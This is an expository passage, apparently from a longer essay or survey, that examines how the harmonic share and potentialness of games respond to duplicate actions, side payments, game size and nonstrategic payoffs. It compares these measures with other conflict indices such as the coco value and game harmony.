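The cyclic share of matching pennies falls to 0.40 when one player has ten copies of tails and to 0.05 with a hundred. An analyst who lists enough copies can make this standard example of pure conflict look almost perfectly aligned.

Duplicate actions can change the harmonic share even when each of a player's actions is listed the same number of times. If Row has p copies of heads and p copies of tails, a random choice from the list still shows heads half the time. But Row has p times as many edges as Column, so its gains count for more in the fit. The harmonic share becomes 4p/(p + 1)², which is 0.89 for two copies of each action and 0.33 for ten. The share stays at 1 only if both players' actions are listed the same number of times.

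Finer action grids can nevertheless leave the measure nearly unchanged. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* finds that in several two-player auctions and contests, potentialness approaches a limit as evenly spaced bid grids become finer. The paper concludes that potentialness is a property of the underlying continuous game and does not depend on the choice of grid. Its experiments support this for evenly spaced grids that both players share. A grid with most of its points among the low bids would be closer to the case of many copies of tails, and the duplication results give no reason to expect the same limit.

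### Weights that repair the split

Abdou and colleagues repair both defects by adding two sets of positive numbers. Each action x of player i has a weight μᵢ(x). Each combination z of the other players' actions has a factor γᵢ(z), which multiplies player i's gains when the others play z. Least squares then fits a potential to the multiplied gains. When player i moves from x to y while the others play z, the squared error on that edge counts in proportion to μᵢ(x) × μᵢ(y) × the product of the weights of the actions in z. If all the weights and factors are 1, this is the original split.

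We divide the weight of tails between its copies. With weights of 1 for heads and ½ for each copy of tails, the two copies together count as much as the single action did, and the harmonic share of matching pennies is 1 again. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would also work. If a player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant, we divide that player's factor γ by the same constant. If Row's payoffs are ten times as large, a factor of 1/10 restores the original gains. Abdou and colleagues prove that, under both rules, transforming any finite game and then splitting it gives the same parts as splitting it and then transforming the parts.

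We can use these theorems to carry weights from one description of a game to another, but not to choose the original weights. If a table lists three actions, we can use the theorems to treat two of them as versions of one action that should share a weight only if their payoffs are exactly the same. A language model's bids of 100 and 100.01 are almost duplicates, but the rule for exact duplicates does not apply to them. Someone has to decide how much of the total weight each region of the action space should get.

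The weights on actions also determine what counts as neutral play. In the original split, uniform play is an equilibrium of every harmonic game. In the weighted split, if each γᵢ is constant, the corresponding equilibrium is for each player to choose each action with probability proportional to its weight. In one of Abdou and colleagues' examples, a three-by-three game is harmonic with equal weights. After they remove Row's duplicate action, the smaller game is harmonic with weights of 2 and 1 on Row's remaining actions, which Row plays with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓ in equilibrium.

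We could choose the weights based on the game itself, for example to bring it as close as possible to a potential game, but if the weights can vary too freely, the harmonic share no longer measures the degree of conflict. In a two-by-two game, the factors γ can rescale each of the four gains separately. Suppose none of the gains is zero. If they form an improvement cycle, we can scale them all to the same size, which gives the flow of matching pennies and a harmonic share of 1. If they do not, some gains around the square are positive and others negative, and we can scale them to add up to zero, which gives a potential game and a harmonic share of 0. The share then only distinguishes games that have an improvement cycle from those that do not.

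A more limited version allows one constant factor per player and still weights all actions equally. Abdou and colleagues identify this as the smallest family of splits that contains the original and is compatible with expected utility theory. It handles differences in payoff units but not duplicate actions.

Some of the weights can come from a model of learning. In Lin and colleagues' analysis of log-linear learning, players who choose almost at random follow a split that weights each player's squared gains by how often that player revises its action. If Row makes 90% of the revisions in matching pennies, the harmonic share in this weighted split is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The same formula applies to copying all of Row's actions, because copying them p times has the same effect on the split as letting Row revise p times as often as Column. Revision rates can be observed, but they describe a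 learning process, and revising more often does not mean a player has more at stake.

### Payments for a player's own action

Suppose someone pays Row an amount c whenever Row shows heads in matching pennies. The payment depends only on Row's action, so it changes Row's own effect but leaves both players' interactions unchanged. The harmonic energy stays at 16, the potential energy rises from 0 to 2c², and the harmonic share becomes 16/(16 + 2c²). This share is 0.89 when c = 1 and 0.07 when c = 10.

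Some of this change reflects a real difference in the game. If c is below 2, the improvement cycle remains, because Row still gains 2 − c by switching to tails when Column shows tails. If c is above 2, the cycle disappears, and Row always shows heads while Column always shows tails. The harmonic energy is 16 in both cases. The share falls smoothly as c increases, with no break at c = 2, where it equals ⅔ and the players' behaviour changes. Column still wins the bet at Row's expense, however large the outside payment.

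Lin and colleagues prove that this holds for all pairwise games, meaning games in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve its own action and at most one other player's. Payments or taxes on own actions never change the harmonic energy of such a game. If that energy is positive, suitable payments can bring the harmonic share as close to 0 as we like. They therefore treat the pair of energies as fundamental and compare the ratio across designs only when the own effects are normalised in a fixed way.

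Payments can also raise the harmonic share. In the junction game, charging each vehicle c for a high claim gives a share of 1/(1 + (1 − 2c)²). A charge of ½ cancels the own effects and raises the share from ½ to 1. A charge of 0.01 raises it only to 0.51, but removes every pure equilibrium. A vehicle that no longer benefits from its high claim is indifferent to lowering it when there is no charge, but gains 0.01 by lowering it when there is one, which completes an improvement cycle. Lin and colleagues show that any charge between 0 and 1 removes every pure equilibrium in every priority game of this kind that has at least one conflict, provided a fixed order among the vehicles settles ties. They conclude that neither energy predicts whether a pure equilibrium exists.

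Auctions are a less artificial example. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the highest losing bid. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* finds that the two have identical harmonic parts, so changing the payment rule alters only the potential and nonstrategic parts. A difference in potentialness between these auctions therefore does not reflect a difference in how much their incentives circulate, but readers could not tell this from a table that reported only potentialness.

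Removing the harmonic part requires payments that depend on what both players do. Lin and colleagues calculate the smallest such transfers for pairwise games and show that one player pays exactly what the other receives. In matching pennies, the required transfer returns the stake to the loser.

### Game size and the random baseline

A harmonic share of 0.5 is high for some sizes of game and low for others. The dimensions of the two parts provide a baseline for each size. If N players have m actions each and every payoff is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the average energy of each part is proportional to its dimension.

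This proportionality carries over from the payoffs to the incentive flow. It follows from a lemma of Candogan and colleagues that the squared size of the flow is m times the squared size of the normalised payoffs, so passing from one to the other stretches every direction equally. The potential part has mᴺ − 1 dimensions, and the potential and harmonic parts together have N·mᴺ⁻¹(m − 1). Hence

expected potential share = (mᴺ − 1) / (N·mᴺ⁻¹(m − 1)).

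For two players, this simplifies to (m + 1)/(2m). As the number of actions grows, it approaches 1/N. The expected harmonic share is 1 minus the expected potential share. If payoffs are drawn from a normal distribution, we can also calculate how far individual games typically are from the expected harmonic share.

| Game | Expected potential share | Expected harmonic share | Standard deviation | Potentialness at the expected share |
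|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 2 actions each | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 2 players, 3 actions each | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 2 players, 10 actions each | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 4 players, 7 actions each | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.007 | 0.39 |
| 8 players, 2 actions each | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

About 18% of random two-by-two games have a harmonic share above 0.5. With four players and seven actions each, a share of 0.5 would be 29 standard deviations below the mean. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* generates a million random games of each size, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and finds that both the average potentialness and its spread fall as the games get larger. The table also accounts for this result. The average energies divide in the same proportions for uniform draws as for normal ones, because those proportions require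 only that payoffs be independent and have equal variance.

We should therefore compare any score with the baseline for games of the same size. The Shapley game's harmonic share of about 0.76 is more than two standard deviations above the average for games with two players and three actions each, so its incentives are unusually cyclic for its size. The same score would not be unusual in a game with eight players and two actions each.

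In real games, the harmonic share can fall as players are added, even while the baseline rises. Lin and colleagues prove that if N vehicles all conflict with one another and each loses 1 for every vehicle that goes ahead of it, the harmonic share is 1/N, however many priority levels there are. It falls from ½ with two vehicles to ⅛ with eight, while the baseline for two levels rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The share falls because potential energy grows faster than harmonic energy, not because eight vehicles have less to fight over. After correcting for the number of profiles and levels, every conflict adds the same amount of harmonic energy, and the number of conflicts rises from 1 to 28. The potential part of the gain from a move is the number of vehicles that the mover can expect to overtake if the others choose at random, and the harmonic part is the deviation from that expectation. As conflicts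 multiply, the expected gain from claiming a higher priority grows faster than the typical deviation from it.

The baseline itself depends on which games we regard as ordinary. Suppose two players' payoffs are random but have a correlation of ρ within each cell of the table. The own effects go into the potential part whatever ρ is, and only the interactions feel the correlation. Harmonic energy then makes up, on average,

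(1 − ρ)/2 × (m − 1)/m

of the total. The left-hand factor describes how opposed the payoffs are, from 0 for common interest to 1 for zero-sum, and the right-hand factor depends only on the number of actions. The right-hand factor is why random zero-sum games become more harmonic as the number of actions grows. Dividing by (m − 1)/m would correct for size within this family of games. The correction has no such meaning for games with a different structure, such as auctions, where the strength of the own effects depends on the rules.

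Work on random flows outside game theory supports the same caution. *Shared-Endpoint Correlations and Hierarchy in Random Flows on Graphs* (2024) notes that uniform randomisation makes almost any dense network of moderate size or larger predominantly cyclic, and calls for study of the many other random models. In *The Network HHD*, if all pairs of n competitors compete and their results are independent, the cyclic part accounts for 1 − 2/n of the expected random variation. This share exceeds half when there are more than four competitors, so uncertainty about the results then makes a tournament look more cyclic than it is.

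Errors in measured payoffs have a similar effect, because independent errors add energy to the potential and harmonic parts in the baseline proportions. Suppose an exact potential game has four players with seven actions each, and the errors contribute as much energy as the true incentives. The measured harmonic share will be about 0.35, although the true share is 0.

### Which version meets which requirement

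In this table, "equalised" means every player's part of the flow has the same energy, and "weighted" refers to the construction of Abdou and colleagues. The payments column refers to pairwise games.

| Measure | Zero harmonic part for every common-interest game | Unchanged if all payoffs are rescaled | Unchanged if one player's payoffs are rescaled | Unchanged by duplicate actions | Unchanged by payments for own actions | Comparable across sizes |
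|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic energy | Yes | No, it keeps the stakes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harmonic share or potentialness | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Equalised harmonic share | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weighted harmonic share | Only if the weights put all players in the same units | Yes | Yes, if the weights change to match | Yes, if the copies divide the weight | No | No |
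| Harmonic share read against a random baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Only relative to the chosen random model |

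## Aligned incentives and shared interests are different things

Agreed units, suitable weights and a baseline for size would still not settle what the harmonic share measures. To isolate that question, suppose that two players have two actions each and that their payoffs are in the same money. As before, each payoff has an average m, an own effect a, an outside effect b and an interaction k:

u₁ = m₁ + a₁x + b₁y + k₁xy

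u₂ = m₂ + a₂y + b₂x + k₂xy

The players' payoffs are identical up to a constant if a₁ = b₂, a₂ = b₁ and k₁ = k₂. The first two equalities mean that each player's action has the same average effect on both players. The harmonic share is 0 whenever k₁ = k₂, even if the first two equalities are far from holding.

The other end of the scale is similar. A zero-sum game requires a₁ = −b₂, a₂ = −b₁ and k₁ = −k₂. A harmonic share of 1 requires k₁ = −k₂ and no own effects, but it doesn't restrict b₁ and b₂, so we can change the outside effects freely without changing the score.

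The equality k₁ = k₂ holds in every symmetric two-by-two game, because swapping the players' roles swaps their payoffs but leaves the product xy the same. Pure coordination, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (in which each player wants the other to back down) therefore all have a harmonic share of 0. Symmetry doesn't guarantee this in games with three actions, since rock-paper-scissors is both symmetric and harmonic.

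### The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0

If defecting is coded as +1, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a = ¾, b = −7/4 and k = −¼. Averaged over the other player's actions, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 and raises the other's by 3.5. The harmonic share is 0, and it would still be 0 if cooperating raised the other player's payoff by 350.

The potential is φ = ¾x + ¾y − ¼xy. Its values run in the opposite direction to the players' total payoff.

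| Outcome | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1.75 | 6 |
| One defects | 0.25 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1.25 | 2 |

The players' incentives follow a common function, so in that sense they are fully aligned. But the function is highest at the outcome with the lowest total payoff, and both players prefer the outcome where it is lowest.

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* reports a potentialness of 1.00 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.94 for the battle of the sexes. The paper uses this index to predict whether learning converges, and both scores are reasonable for that purpose because its learning algorithm reaches a pure equilibrium in both games. If potentialness were read as a measure of alignment, however, the Prisoner's Dilemma would count as the more harmonious game.

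The 0.94 also depends on the version of the game. The earlier example, with payoffs of 3 and 2, is an exact potential game. So is the usual version, in which the players get 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they separate. Both interactions in the usual version are ¾, so its potentialness is exactly 1. The paper takes its payoffs from a 2007 textbook and does not print them, but a score below 1 requires unequal interactions. Without own effects, a difference of about 14% between the interactions is enough to produce 0.94. The score is lower because one player has more at stake in coordinating, not because the players disagree about where to go.

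### Four games with the same incentives

In the button game, with payoffs u₁ = (x − y)/2 and u₂ = (y − x)/2, each player can only take from the other, yet both interactions and the harmonic share are zero. Candogan and colleagues give these payoffs as an example of a zero-sum game that has a potential.

Very different games can share the button game's incentive flow. *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?* (García-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri, 2022) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma and changes only its nonstrategic part. The table shows three of the paper's games next to the button game. "Acting" means pressing the button in the button game and not cooperating in the others. The fourth outcome, in which only Column acts, mirrors the one in which only Row does.

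| Game | Neither acts | Only Row acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button game | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6, 6 | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Harsher dilemma | 7.5, 7.5 | 8.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| No dilemma | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 7.5 | 8.5, 8.5 |

In all four games, a player gains 1 by acting, whatever the other does. Acting makes the other player lose 1 in the button game, 3 in the first dilemma and 6 in the second. In the last game it makes the other player gain 6, so selfish players arrive at the best outcome for both.

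No measure calculated from the incentive flow alone can distinguish these games. This includes the harmonic share, potentialness and, for any fixed choice of weights, the weighted split of Abdou and colleagues. A better formula for combining the two energies could not solve this, because the flow doesn't contain the information needed to tell the games apart.

### A harmonic game with a large common gain

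The opposite error is also possible. Suppose two people play matching pennies, but showing heads also gives the other player 10 and showing tails takes 10 from them. If x and y are the first and second player's choices, with heads as 1 and tails as −1, their payoffs are u₁ = xy + 10y and u₂ = −xy + 10x.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 11, 9 | −11, 11 |
| **Row: tails** | 9, −9 | −9, −11 |

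The incentive flow is the same as in ordinary matching pennies, so the harmonic share is 1. In the only equilibrium, both players still choose each action with probability 1/2, and each has an average payoff of 0.

If both showed heads instead, Row would get 11 and Column 9. Both would sign a binding agreement to do so. It would have to be binding because Column could then gain 2 by switching to tails. Each player gains or loses 1 in the contest over matching, while the favour each can do the other is worth 10. This would still count as a game of pure conflict under the strongest version of the claim about harmonic games.

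The theorem that links harmonic games to zero-sum games still holds, because it applies only to the normalised game, which lacks the terms 10y and 10x.

### Two kinds of game inside the potential part

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* explains these cases with a finer split into four components. Its main example is a symmetric game with three actions per player.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
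|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 4, 4 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Row: 2** | 1, −1 | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| **Row: 3** | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 2, 2 |

This game is the sum of four simpler ones:

- A normalised common-interest game, in which both players get 2 if they choose the same action and −1 if they do not.
- A normalised zero-sum game, which here is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1.
- A game in which each player gets 1 for choosing action 1, whatever the other does.
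- A nonstrategic game, in which each player gets 1 if the other chooses action 1.

The game that rewards action 1 is strategically equivalent both to a common-interest game and to a zero-sum game. With two players, equivalence to a common-interest game requires equal interactions and equivalence to a zero-sum game requires opposite ones, so both can hold only if the interactions are zero. Each player's incentives then depend only on its own action. Unless there is a tie, each player has a dominant strategy, an action that is strictly better than its others whatever the opponent does.

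The standard split puts both this class and the common-interest component in the potential part. If both players have the same number of actions, the normalised zero-sum component is the harmonic part. In the example, the energies are 108 for the common-interest component, 12 for the own effects and 36 for rock-paper-scissors, so the harmonic share is 36/156, or 0.23.

In two-by-two games, the potential energy has two terms. The first, 8(a₁² + a₂²), is the energy of the own effects, and the second, 4(k₁ + k₂)², is the energy of the common-interest component. We can therefore split the potential energies from earlier into these two parts. For the battle of the sexes, we use the version with payoffs of 3 and 2, whose interactions are both 5/4.

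| Game | Own effects | Common interest | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Battle of the sexes (payoffs 3 and 2) | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Button game | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Junction game | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The battle of the sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma both have a harmonic share of 0. In the battle of the sexes, almost all of the energy comes from the players' mutual wish to choose the same event, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 90% of it comes from each player's private reason to defect. Acting on a private reason can have any effect on the other player, as the four games with identical incentives show.

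The remaining 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma reflects a small common bonus for choosing different actions, not the players' shared interest in cooperating. The bonus arises because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. This difference also puts the usual Prisoner's Dilemma just outside the class of games with zero interactions, although *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* lists it as an example of that class. The first dilemma of García-Galocha and colleagues does belong to the class, because defecting always gains 1.

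We could leave out the own effects and compare only the common-interest and zero-sum components. That ratio would not change if someone paid a player for its own action. But the button game would have no score, because both of its components are zero.

With three or more players, the class also includes games without dominant strategies. The example in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are three firms with outputs s₁, s₂ and s₃, and each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus total output. Firm 1 then earns

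12s₁ − s₁² − s₁s₂ − s₁s₃.

The term s₁s₂ lowers the profits of firms 1 and 2 equally. Firm 3 cannot affect this term, so we can add any multiple of it to firm 3's payoff without changing any incentives. If we subtract s₁s₂ from firm 3's payoff, all three firms lose the same amount, as in a common-interest game. If we add 2s₁s₂ instead, the three changes sum to zero, as in a zero-sum game. The same method works for the other two pairs, and we can treat each firm's own terms in a similar way. With only two firms, there is no third payoff to adjust, and the game is equivalent only to a common-interest game.

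The incentives of these three competitors are therefore consistent with both a partnership and a zero-sum contest. In equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units and earns 9. If each produced 2 units, each would earn 12, but any one of them could then raise its profit to 15 by producing 3. The harmonic share is 0, and the potential is highest at the equilibrium, where each firm earns 9 rather than 12.

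### How the nonstrategic part determines who is better off

The outside effects belong to the nonstrategic part, which does not affect equilibria but can completely change how good they are. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only the nonstrategic part can make a game's pure equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. The result requires the game to have at least one pure equilibrium, because every finite game has at least one Pareto optimal outcome.

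Their construction has two steps. First, they shift each player's payoffs so that everyone gets 0 at every pure equilibrium. Then they look at each combination of the others' actions that is not part of any pure equilibrium, and subtract a large constant from the player's payoffs there. Both steps treat all of the player's own actions alike, so no gain from deviating changes. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the construction gives this game:

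| | Column: cooperate | Column: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: cooperate** | −3, −3 | −1, −1 |
| **Row: defect** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting still gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But mutual defection is now the best outcome for both players, and their payoffs are identical in every outcome, equal to the potential up to a constant. The split cannot distinguish this game from the original dilemma.

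Making an equilibrium worse is just as easy. In a game where every player has at least two actions, any pure equilibrium can be compared with an outcome in which every player acts differently. If each player receives a large enough bonus whenever all the others choose their actions from that outcome, everyone will prefer it to the equilibrium. The equilibrium still survives, because no player can obtain the bonus by changing only its own action.

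This matters even if all players agree on which equilibrium is best. In *With Potential Games, Which Outcome Is Better?*, Guisasola and Saari (2020) describe two-by-two games with the same coefficients under other names. They show how the outside effects can make the outcome with the highest potential differ from the one with the highest total payoff. One of their examples starts from u₁ = x + 4xy and u₂ = y + 4xy, which gives two pure equilibria. Each player gets 5 if both choose +1 and 3 if both choose −1, and the potential is also higher when both choose +1.

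They then subtract 3y from Row's payoff and 3x from Column's. The players now get 2 each at the first equilibrium and 6 each at the second. The potential has not changed, so its maximum is still at the first equilibrium, which both players now like less. That equilibrium is also still risk-dominant, which here means that a player loses more by deviating alone from it than from the second. The loss is 10 at the first and 6 at the second in both versions.

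Guisasola and Saari note that researchers have linked risk-dominant equilibria to long-run behaviour under log-linear learning. A population can therefore follow its common potential to a convention everyone would like to replace. Economists use such games to study whether an innovation will displace an established practice. Guisasola and Saari argue that the mismatch between potential and total payoff is more than a curiosity, since suitable outside effects can give any of the four outcomes the highest total payoff.

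### What the defenders can say

Defenders of the split can reply that it is meant to describe strategic behaviour, not to rank outcomes. A player choosing an action compares only the results of its own available actions, so equilibria depend only on the differences between those results. Any part of Row's payoff that depends only on Column's action gives Row no reason to act differently, so a description of Row's incentives should leave it out.

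Candogan and colleagues support this reply by comparing their split with an alternative for two-player games. The alternative gives both players the average of their payoffs as a common-interest part and treats the remainder as a zero-sum part. Suppose Row receives x and Column receives y, and neither player affects the other's payoff. The average is (x + y)/2, which leaves (x − y)/2 for Row and (y − x)/2 for Column. This remainder is exactly the button game. The alternative split therefore has a zero-sum part even though the players don't affect each other, whereas the harmonic share is correctly 0.

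This is a good argument against the rival split, but it doesn't establish that the harmonic share measures conflict. The harmonic share is also 0 in the button game, where the players only take from each other.

The defence does hold for the results about behaviour. The harmonic part still limits how well a common objective can represent the players' incentives, and the theorems about equilibria hold regardless of outside effects. García-Galocha and colleagues note that the same invariance applies to well-known models of imperfectly rational play, such as quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but make mistakes. Anyone who wants to predict what selfish players will do can ignore the nonstrategic part.

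The defence gives up the ordinary meaning of "conflicts between the interests of the players". If only deviation gains count, the phrase can refer only to incentives that fail to follow a common function. Deviation gains alone do not determine whether one player harms another, whether both would accept an agreement, or how much they lose without one. The answers also depend on the outside effects, which some other indices of conflict include. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* acknowledges part of this in a footnote, quoting earlier work that says games with the same incentive flow can differ in efficiency.

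The defence also assumes that players ignore payoffs they cannot influence. García-Galocha and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, using three-by-three games that differed only in their nonstrategic parts. They kept each player's average payoff constant, so changes in overall stakes could not explain the results. The Nash equilibrium remained a strong predictor of people's choices, but behaviour changed significantly in at least one of the two player roles, and often in both.

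The effect was largest when the change affected which outcomes were Pareto optimal. The experimenters also tested a rule that each player chooses the action that gives the other the highest sum of payoffs. This rule predicted little unless it also led to the outcome with the highest combined payoff. People seem to have responded more to the prospect of a better joint result than to the chance to be generous.

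A defender can fairly answer that the experiment's tables listed money, while a game's payoffs should include everything the players care about. If people care about each other's earnings, they are playing a different game from the one in the table. But this makes the outside effects matter again. If Row gives Column's payoff a weight of λ relative to its own, Row's own effect changes from a₁ to a₁ + λb₂, so the effect on Column becomes a reason for Row to act.

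In the game with payoffs xy + 10y and −xy + 10x, heads becomes the dominant strategy for both players if each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.1. They then earn 11 and 9, and the resulting game's harmonic share is 0.45 instead of 1. In ordinary matching pennies, the same weight leaves the harmonic share at 1, and both players still toss fair coins.

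## Other ways to measure conflict in a game

Most other measures of conflict use the payoffs directly, so they include the outside effects that the harmonic share leaves out. Their results often differ from the harmonic share and from each other.

### Common interest plus pure opposition

The split that Candogan and colleagues compared with their own gives each player the average (u₁ + u₂)/2 as a common-interest part. In the zero-sum part that remains, Row gets (u₁ − u₂)/2 and Column gets the negative of that. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parts are:

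| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-interest part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects always gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part, but loses 0.5 in the common-interest part if the other player cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. The gain is larger than the loss in both cases, which is a natural way to describe the dilemma. The harmonic split instead puts all of these incentives in its potential part.

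Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split a two-player game into a common-interest part and a zero-sum part to recommend a fair deal between players who can sign contracts and pay each other. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff in the common-interest part plus that player's minmax value in the zero-sum part, which is what the player gets when both play that part optimally.

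In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. Sellers at the same place split the demand. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. Their combined earnings are highest, at $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, so the common-interest part gives each $120. The zero-sum part is worth −$25 to the first seller and $25 to the second, who has the stronger position. The coco value therefore gives the first seller $95 and the second $145. The first seller makes $40 at the airport, so the second pays it $55.

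An arbitrator can use the coco value to divide the gains, but it doesn't measure how much the players' interests conflict. Demuynck and colleagues construct two other games with the same coco value, 95 for one player and 145 for the other. In one game, both players like the same outcome best and their payoffs always differ by the same amount. The other is almost zero-sum. This difference doesn't affect the final division if the players can make side payments, but it matters a great deal if they can't.

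One advantage of the coco value over the harmonic share is that adding a duplicate action never changes it. This property is one of the six axioms that Kalai and Kalai use to single out the coco value. The value also requires a common unit of payoff, since one player's money must be worth the same to the other, and it is limited to two players because the minmax value has no direct equivalent for more. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2021) defines a value for any number of players that equals the coco value when there are two. The definition uses the zero-sum game between each possible coalition and the remaining players.

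### The zero-sum share of payoff variation

Demuynck and colleagues turn the same split into an index of competitiveness. They first subtract each player's average payoff over all outcomes. If v₁ and v₂ are the resulting payoffs, the index is

index = Σ(v₁ − v₂)² / (2 Σ(v₁² + v₂²)),

where both sums run over all outcomes. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2019), in *Measuring Competitiveness and Cooperativeness*, describe it as the share of payoff variation that the zero-sum part captures. It is 0 if the players' payoffs differ only by a constant and 1 if they always add up to the same total. They justify it by two properties: the index falls as a game moves away from its zero-sum part and rises as it moves away from its common-interest part.

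In a two-by-two game with own effects a, outside effects b and interactions k, the index becomes

index = [(a₁ − b₂)² + (a₂ − b₁)² + (k₁ − k₂)²] / [2(a₁² + a₂² + b₁² + b₂² + k₁² + k₂²)].

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a = ¾, b = −7/4 and k = −¼ for both players. The numerator is 2 × 2.5² = 12.5 and the denominator is 14.75, so the zero-sum part accounts for about 85% of the variation. The harmonic share is 0.

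The effects of players' actions on each other explain the whole gap. Unlike the harmonic share, the index compares these effects with the actions' effects on the players who take them. On average, defecting raises the defector's payoff by 1.5 and lowers the other player's by 3.5, and the difference between these two effects accounts for all of the 12.5.

Changing only the outside effects leaves the harmonic share at 0 but moves the index a long way.

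| Average effect of defecting on the other player | Index |
|---|---|
| Gains 1.5 | 0.00 |
| No effect | 0.45 |
| Loses 1.67 | 0.95 |
| Loses 3.5 (the usual dilemma) | 0.85 |
| Loses 350 | 0.50 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that making defection a hundred times more harmful lowers the index from 0.85 to 0.50. Each player's payoff then depends almost entirely on the other's action. Since the two players act separately, their payoffs are nearly uncorrelated across the table, and uncorrelated payoffs score 0.50, halfway between common interest and conflict. Two players who have no effect on each other also score 0.50.

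The index also doesn't depend on how each player's actions affect the payoffs. Suppose we swap the two unequal outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that a lone cooperator gets 5 and a lone defector gets 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and two selfish players end up with 3 each. The index is still 0.85, because the table contains the same four pairs of payoffs.

For more than two players, the common-interest part is the average of everyone's payoffs. Demuynck and colleagues apply this to a public goods game in which each of N players has one unit to keep or contribute, and every contributed unit pays α to each player. They find

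index = (N − 1) / ((αN − 1)² + N − 1).

With four players, the index is 1 when α = 0.25, because a contribution then only redistributes money. It falls to 0.89 at α = 0.4 and 0.43 at α = 0.75, which is sensible because contributions create more value when α is higher. The harmonic share is 0 throughout, because keeping a unit gains a player 1 − α whatever the others do.

The effect of group size is harder to interpret. If α is 0.5, the index falls from 0.75 with four players to 0.36 with ten. Each contribution helps more people in the larger group, but each player's incentive to keep its money is unchanged, and the group loses more if everyone keeps theirs. Chance also affects comparisons between group sizes. If all payoffs are independent random draws with the same variance, the zero-sum part is expected to account for (N − 1)/N of the variation, which is 50% for two players and 90% for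 ten. Unlike the baseline for the harmonic share, this baseline doesn't depend on the number of actions.

Demuynck and colleagues also study contests, where players spend resources to win something from each other. The index is 0.48 for a version of the Tullock contest in which the chance of winning a prize depends on the cube of each player's spending. This game is not close to zero-sum because both players would benefit if they both spent less.

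In another contest, each of two players divides 20 units between production and fighting. Their total output depends on the units they don't spend on fighting, and an exponent r determines how strongly fighting affects each player's share. The published index is 0.236 for r = 1 and 0.433 for r = 4. However, the calculation subtracts v/8 as the average payoff, where v = 20, and the correct average is v²/8. Correcting this gives about 0.40 and 0.62. The index is still higher for r = 4, which agrees with the experiment, in which people fought more and earned less when r was 4.

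### Payoff correlation and laboratory behaviour

An older measure uses the correlation between the players' payoffs. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, calls this "game harmony". It runs from −1 for constant-sum games to 1 for games in which one player's payoff is a rising linear function of the other's. If the players' payoffs have the same variance, game harmony equals 1 − 2 × index, which gives −0.69 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.85 for the battle of the sexes.

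Rescaling one player's payoffs changes the index but not the correlation. If we multiply Row's payoffs in matching pennies by ten, the index and the harmonic share both fall from 1 to 0.60. But the correlation is undefined if one player always gets the same payoff, and it can jump when that player's payoffs start to vary even slightly. With more players, Zizzo averages the correlations over all pairs. This compresses the conflict end of the scale, because the average for N players with equal variances cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), so a zero-sum game between ten such players scores only −0.11.

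Both the index and the correlation depend on how many times the table lists each action. Demuynck and colleagues allow weights on the actions, and Zizzo suggests merging equivalent actions first.

The best argument for harmony measures is that they predict how people play in experiments. In *Game Harmony as a Predictor of Cooperation in 2 x 2 Games*, Zizzo and Tan find that simple harmony measures explain at least two thirds of the variance in average cooperation across games including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and several trust games. Zizzo reports that harmony also explains about 80% of the variance in behaviour in a classic set of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. If those games were symmetric, the harmonic share would be 0 for all of them, so it could not explain any of the variation within that set.

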